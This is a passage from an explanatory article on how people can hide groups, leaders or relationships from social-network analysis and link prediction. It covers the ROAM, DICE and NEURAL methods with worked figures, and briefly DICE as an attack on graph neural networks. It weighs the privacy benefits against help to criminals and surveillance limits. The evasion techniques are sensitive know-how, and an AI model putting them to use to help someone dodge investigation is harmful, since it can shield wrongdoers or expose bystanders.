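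They illustrate it with six members of the karate club. A version that simply lowered modularity as much as possible split the six between two communities but cut one off from the other five. The safeness version also split them between two communities, but kept all six connected. It scored 0.436 on the researchers' own deception score, which runs from 0 to about 1 and rewards staying connected, while the modularity version scored 0.307.

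Mittal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, compared their method, NEURAL, directly with DICE. It uses a score called permanence, which measures how firmly a node belongs to its community:

permanence = (inside ties) / (*E* × all ties) − (1 − *c*)

Here *E* is the largest number of ties the node has to any one other community, and *c* is the share of pairs of its inside neighbours that are tied to each other. In the earlier group of four, a member with three inside ties and one outside tie has a permanence of 3/(1 × 4) = 0.75. A second tie to the same outside community lowers it to 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3. Cutting an inside tie instead would lower it only to 0.67, but would also lower the permanence of the two members who know both people.

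NEURAL repeatedly makes the change that lowers permanence the most. Mittal and colleagues showed that only DICE's two moves, cutting internal ties and adding external ones, are useful for this. They report that NEURAL clearly outperformed DICE, Nagaraja's method, the safeness method and random changes on seven real networks, against six detection algorithms and on all four of their measures. Since NEURAL and DICE use the same moves, NEURAL's improvement over DICE comes from choosing the ties well. However, a group using NEURAL needs to know which communities the detection algorithm found, which DICE doesn't require.

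Bernini and colleagues studied a related problem, in which one person wants to stop the software from placing them in a particular community. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses which of the person's ties to cut or add. An attempt succeeds if the person's new community overlaps with the old one by no more than a set amount. They trained the program against Greedy and tested it against Greedy, Louvain and Walktrap.

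The table shows some of their success rates with the largest budget, which was about 8 changes in the small network and 68 in the large one.

| Network | Detection algorithm | Trained program | Random changes | ROAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, 112 nodes | Greedy | 88% | 71% | 45% |
| Words, 112 nodes | Walktrap | 77% | 66% | 42% |
| Facebook, 6,386 nodes | Greedy | 45% | 36% | 8% |
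| Facebook, 6,386 nodes | Walktrap | 36% | 34% | 18% |

The program usually did best, but its lead over random changes in the last row is within the margin of error. It also lost in some cases, such as a network of 4,941 nodes where ROAM beat it by 65% to 50% against Walktrap with the smallest budget. ROAM's poor results elsewhere aren't surprising, since it was designed to lower centrality. Bernini and colleagues didn't test DICE, so their results don't show that their method is better than DICE. The program also requires data on the whole network and the ability to run the detection algorithm, which a platform has but an ordinary user usually doesn't.

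### DICE as an attack on graph neural networks

Researchers have also used DICE in work on graph neural networks, machine learning models that make predictions from a network's ties. A typical task is to predict the subject of each paper in a citation network. Connected nodes tend to have the same label, and these models often rely on this pattern, so an attacker can cause wrong predictions by changing ties.

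Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann used a version of DICE as a baseline for such attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). At each step, it randomly either removes a tie between two nodes with the same label or adds one between two nodes with different labels. "Internal" here refers to a shared label, and the changes can be anywhere in the network. They are meant to make the model less accurate overall, not to hide a particular group. This version also needs the true label of every node, including those the model has to predict, whereas the original needs only a list of the group's members and their ties.

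## Who gains from such hiding, and does it protect privacy?

In the 2016 preprint, Waniek and colleagues named three groups that could benefit from research on hiding: the general public, oppressed activists, and security agencies that want to understand how terrorists escape detection. The public and the activists want to hide, while the agencies want to find people who do, so it isn't obvious that all three can gain from the same results.

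### The argument from privacy

The argument that hiding helps the public starts with how much software can infer about people from their social ties. People tend to resemble their friends, so if most of someone's friends list the same employer, that person may well work there too. A person can therefore lose privacy through other people's disclosures. The preprint cites a 2010 study in which Alan Mislove and colleagues inferred private information about Facebook users from the network's structure and from what some other users had disclosed.

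Other researchers had already proposed protections, including strict laws, privacy-preserving algorithms, and markets in which people sell their own data. Waniek and colleagues argued that few of these were in use, and cited a Facebook report showing a worldwide rise in government requests for user data. They also thought authoritarian governments, which police social media and censor critics, were unlikely to introduce effective privacy laws. Activists in such countries would have to protect themselves, and they can change their own ties without waiting for a law or a platform to help.

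Protecting privacy is a good reason to study hiding, but ROAM and DICE serve that purpose only partly. Neither method is designed to stop software from inferring private facts such as a person's employer, and the researchers didn't test them for this. In the tests, ROAM lowered the rank of the most prominent person in a network, so it suits an organiser or a blogger with a following much better than an average user.

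### Dissidents and terrorists

In public, the researchers emphasised different beneficiaries. In Science in Poland's *Hiding leaders in social networks?*, Michalak told the Polish news agency PAP that the idea came from reports about Chinese dissidents and internet censorship. The team wondered whether bloggers and activists could hide their importance from network analysis. In the University of Warsaw's press release *Prywatność w sieci* (2018), he spoke of the public's privacy and of political bloggers under authoritarian regimes. He added that the team was also examining how criminals can manipulate their networks.

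Rahwan's press statement was mostly about security. According to TahawulTech's *Research develops algorithms to detect evasion efforts in social networks*, he said the work could help counter-terrorism units and law enforcement understand how criminals and terrorists escape detection. He warned of the "tremendous power of fake connections" and said an estimated 55% of people accept friend requests from strangers, some of whom may be malicious.

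These statements are compatible. Michalak also described the results as a hint for law enforcement, and both arguments appear in the preprint. The difference may simply be one of audience, since Rahwan's university in Abu Dhabi presented the project as a contribution to the United Arab Emirates' security.

But "tremendous power" overstates the evidence. In tests, DICE only partly disguised groups, and ROAM adds ties by introducing the evader's contacts to each other, not by connecting with strangers. Rahwan and his colleagues also used the 55% figure for the opposite purpose in a 2019 paper on hiding relationships, to support the idea that ordinary users could find strangers willing to connect with them as camouflage.

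### Does the work help criminals?

A gang leader can follow any hiding rule that is simple enough for an activist. The researchers don't deny this, and their best-known example of successful hiding is Mohamed Atta. They reply that security agencies need to know how easily people can mislead generic tools. Their preprint recommends specialised tools that consider the nature of the people and ties as well as the pattern of connections. Such a tool might give more weight to a shared flat than to a Facebook friendship.

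The 2018 article also suggests that counter-terrorism units could look for people whose ranking changes "suspiciously and unexpectedly" after a few modifications, a suggestion quoted in Vice's *How to Hide Within a Social Network*. Rahwan told TahawulTech that the team would go on to develop algorithms that detect evasion, for example by spotting fake connections. The later game between an evader and a suspicious analyst partly fulfilled this plan, since it produced advice for analysts on which centrality measure to use.

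The researchers could also say that terrorists were already evading surveillance without academic help. In their 2017 research programme, Michalak and colleagues describe how members of the Islamic State changed aliases, made their profiles private and moved to encrypted apps. Sometimes a whole group staged its disappearance from social media and reappeared elsewhere under new names. But none of these methods involves changing ties to manipulate a ranking, so they aren't evidence that terrorists already knew of something like ROAM.

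The reply is a good reason to tell agencies about the weakness, but a weaker one for publishing a method that, in the researchers' own words, lay people can readily implement. Still, the publication probably gave criminals little practical help, because ROAM's basic idea is to keep a distance from prominent associates and work through go-betweens, which a careful criminal could easily think of alone.

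A more serious problem is that countermeasures work against dissidents as well as terrorists. If a counter-terrorism unit can learn to flag people who drop a prominent contact and introduce that contact to others, so can a government that hunts bloggers. Better countermeasures therefore leave activists with less to gain from hiding. The preprint presents the benefits to each side together without discussing this conflict.

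The public could also lose. A tool that uses information about the nature of people and their ties needs more personal data than one that uses only the pattern of ties. People often change their ties for innocent reasons, such as a new job or a divorce, so a tool that searches for sudden changes would probably flag many of them.

Hiding can also expose someone else. Michalak gave PAP the example of a physicist who leads a conspiracy of physicists and sociologists. The leader's friendship with a popular sociologist is the only link between the two groups. To hide, the leader ends the friendship and introduces the sociologist to a shy physicist friend. All contact between the groups now runs through the shy physicist, who will look important to an analyst. If the analyst works for the secret police, the shy physicist may be the first to be arrested, a risk Michalak didn't mention.

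### Hiding a relationship

Ordinary people may have more use for hiding a single relationship, for example with a journalist, a doctor or a lover. Leaving the person off a friends list isn't enough, because "link prediction" software estimates which unconnected people know each other. Facebook uses such software to suggest friends, and researchers have proposed using it to find hidden connections between terrorists.

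*How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studied an evader who leaves some relationships undeclared and changes other ties to stop link prediction software from identifying them. It considered nine common similarity scores, all of which rise with the number of contacts two people share. Finding the best changes is NP-complete for all nine, so the researchers proposed two rules of thumb. The first cuts the evader's ties to people who also know the hidden contact. The second adds ties that make other pairs look more similar, so that the hidden pair drops down the software's list of predictions.

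One of the nine scores, the Jaccard index, is the number of contacts two people share divided by the number of people who are a contact of at least one of them. Suppose two people have ten contacts each and share four, which makes 16 different people in total. One of the two then makes a single change:

| Change | Jaccard index |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Cuts a contact they share | 3/16 = 0.19 |
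| Adds a contact the other doesn't have | 4/17 = 0.24 |
| Cuts a contact the other doesn't have | 4/15 = 0.27 |

Cutting the right tie lowers the score much more than adding one does, and cutting the wrong tie raises it.

The simulations showed a similar pattern. The largest used 829,725 phone calls between 248,763 customers of a European telecom operator. The researchers picked ten random people with at least nine contacts each and, for each person, five random sets of three relationships to hide. With up to five changes allowed, cutting ties made the relationships considerably harder to guess, while adding ties had almost no effect. Adding ties helped in smaller networks, but less than cutting them. Random changes sometimes left the relationships more exposed. Hiding was harder in larger and sparser networks, which is a disadvantage for users of the big social platforms.

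Five changes can be a lot for someone with few contacts. A person with nine who hides three and cuts five has only one visible contact left. The researchers acknowledge that the evader also has to know who the hidden contact's other contacts are. An evader acting without that person's help may not know this.

Link prediction also creates a problem for ROAM, although this is an inference from how the two methods work, which the researchers did not test. ROAM's new ties give the evader and the dropped neighbour more contacts in common. In the seven-person network from the earlier sections, *v* and *a* share no contacts at first, but after ROAM they share *b* and *c*. Software that counts shared contacts would then rank *v* and *a* first among its guesses, tied with *b* and *c*. If *v* and *a* are still in touch privately, ROAM has made their relationship easier to discover.

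### Can people do this on their own?

Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, tested people instead of simulated evaders. They recruited 1,168 participants online and compared them with algorithms at inferring three kinds of hidden fact and at protecting them:

- the gender of the author of a Yelp review;
- the country, out of 23, where someone took a set of 16 photos;
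- a missing tie in an artificial network of 15 nodes.

To protect the missing tie, participants chose three changes from a list of eight. Four would make link prediction much less accurate, and the other four would have little effect. The review and photo tasks worked the same way, with words to replace or photos to remove.

The algorithms did better than the participants on all six tasks. When the task was to hide something, the participants did about as well as random choice. They picked changes with a large effect less often than the algorithms did, which suggests that they couldn't tell what affects the software's results.

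However, the software and the participants both failed to find most of the missing ties, even though nobody had tried to protect them. For each network, the researchers compared the algorithm's guess at the missing tie with the participants' most common guess. Both were wrong in 90% of the networks, only the algorithm was right in 6%, and only the participants were right in 3%. The algorithm was still clearly better than chance, since a random guess among the about 75 possible ties would be right a little over 1% of the time.

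Waniek and colleagues conclude that people need tools or simple rules to protect their privacy. They warn that people who rely on intuition may share data in the false belief that their changes have made it safe. That seems right, but the study doesn't show how well people would do after learning a rule such as ROAM. The algorithms had training, but the researchers gave the participants none because they wanted to know how an average internet user would do. The participants were also looking at pictures of tiny artificial networks, not their own friends.

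None of these studies had real users change their own ties or tested the methods against a working analyst. The researchers describe their tests of ROAM, DICE and the link prediction rules as simulations. The difference from real use matters a great deal for privacy, because every new tie succeeds in a simulation, while in practice ROAM depends on a prominent contact agreeing to befriend several people at the evader's suggestion. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that DICE needs consent too. An investigator would also have informants, documents and other evidence besides a ranking.

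### What changing ties can't hide

Changing ties can at best fool an analyst who sees only the current network. In the 2019 study, Waniek and colleagues concede that an analyst may have a history of the changes and could use it to recover the original ties. A platform can easily keep such a history, and a government may be able to demand it. The researchers suggest that an evader facing such an analyst can avoid creating the tie in the first place, for example by not making a phone call, but this doesn't help with calls already on record.

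Even people who stay off a platform are exposed to this kind of inference. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012) found that the operator of a social network could predict with a high rate of success whether two non-members knew each other.

Algorithms have also inferred ethnicity, intelligence and sexual orientation from Facebook "likes", according to research cited in *Hiding opinions from machine learning* (Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan, 2022). An evader who changes ties but not likes does nothing to prevent this.

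Software can even infer people's social ties from their behaviour. In May 2026, Yan Leng of the University of Texas at Austin and four colleagues published *When Behavioral Data Betray Users* in *Information Systems Research*. They used public Yelp data from Louisiana and Pennsylvania to guess which reviewers were friends, then checked the results against the reviewers' public friends lists. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Online Reviews Risk Cyberattacks*, the method found 49% of the true ties among 4,299 reviewers while wrongly flagging 10% of the unconnected pairs. When the researchers allowed it to flag 20% of those pairs, it found 63% of the ties. Review length was the best clue, because people adjust how much they write to how much their friends write.

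So a reviewer who deletes a friend from the list may still reveal the friendship by how they write. But the method is far from reliable. A group of 4,299 people contains millions of pairs, and even if the researchers compared only people in the same state, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean more than 400,000 wrong guesses. Scammers could still profit despite these errors. Leng and colleagues estimate that someone who used the guesses to impersonate people's friends would earn a return of 109% on 500 attempts and 1,098% on 10,000. An investigator looking for the leader of a group would need much better data.

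Leng and colleagues want platforms to protect users by adding carefully designed noise to the data they release, for example by slightly changing the lengths of reviews. In their simulations, this made small scam campaigns unprofitable. Waniek and colleagues prefer tools that users control, because platforms have a poor record of protecting data. Both proposals have merit, but noise in public data protects users only from outsiders. The platform still has the original data, which governments may be able to obtain.

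Governments often don't need to analyse social ties. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) has chapters on social media monitoring, but also on facial recognition, spyware and the extraction of data from mobile phones. An agency that can read an activist's phone can see their real contacts, whatever their public friends list shows.

*ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They obtained documents showing that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. The government also sought contractors to write daily summaries of negative references to ICE. Wilkins doesn't mention network analysis, and a critic who rearranged their ties would be just as visible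 to this kind of monitoring, because it tracks what people post.

*ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a document that says users can opt out by not posting. As with cutting ties, people would protect themselves by giving up what they wanted to use the network for. Opponents of the monitoring are instead challenging it in court on free speech grounds, an option that activists under authoritarian governments usually don't have.
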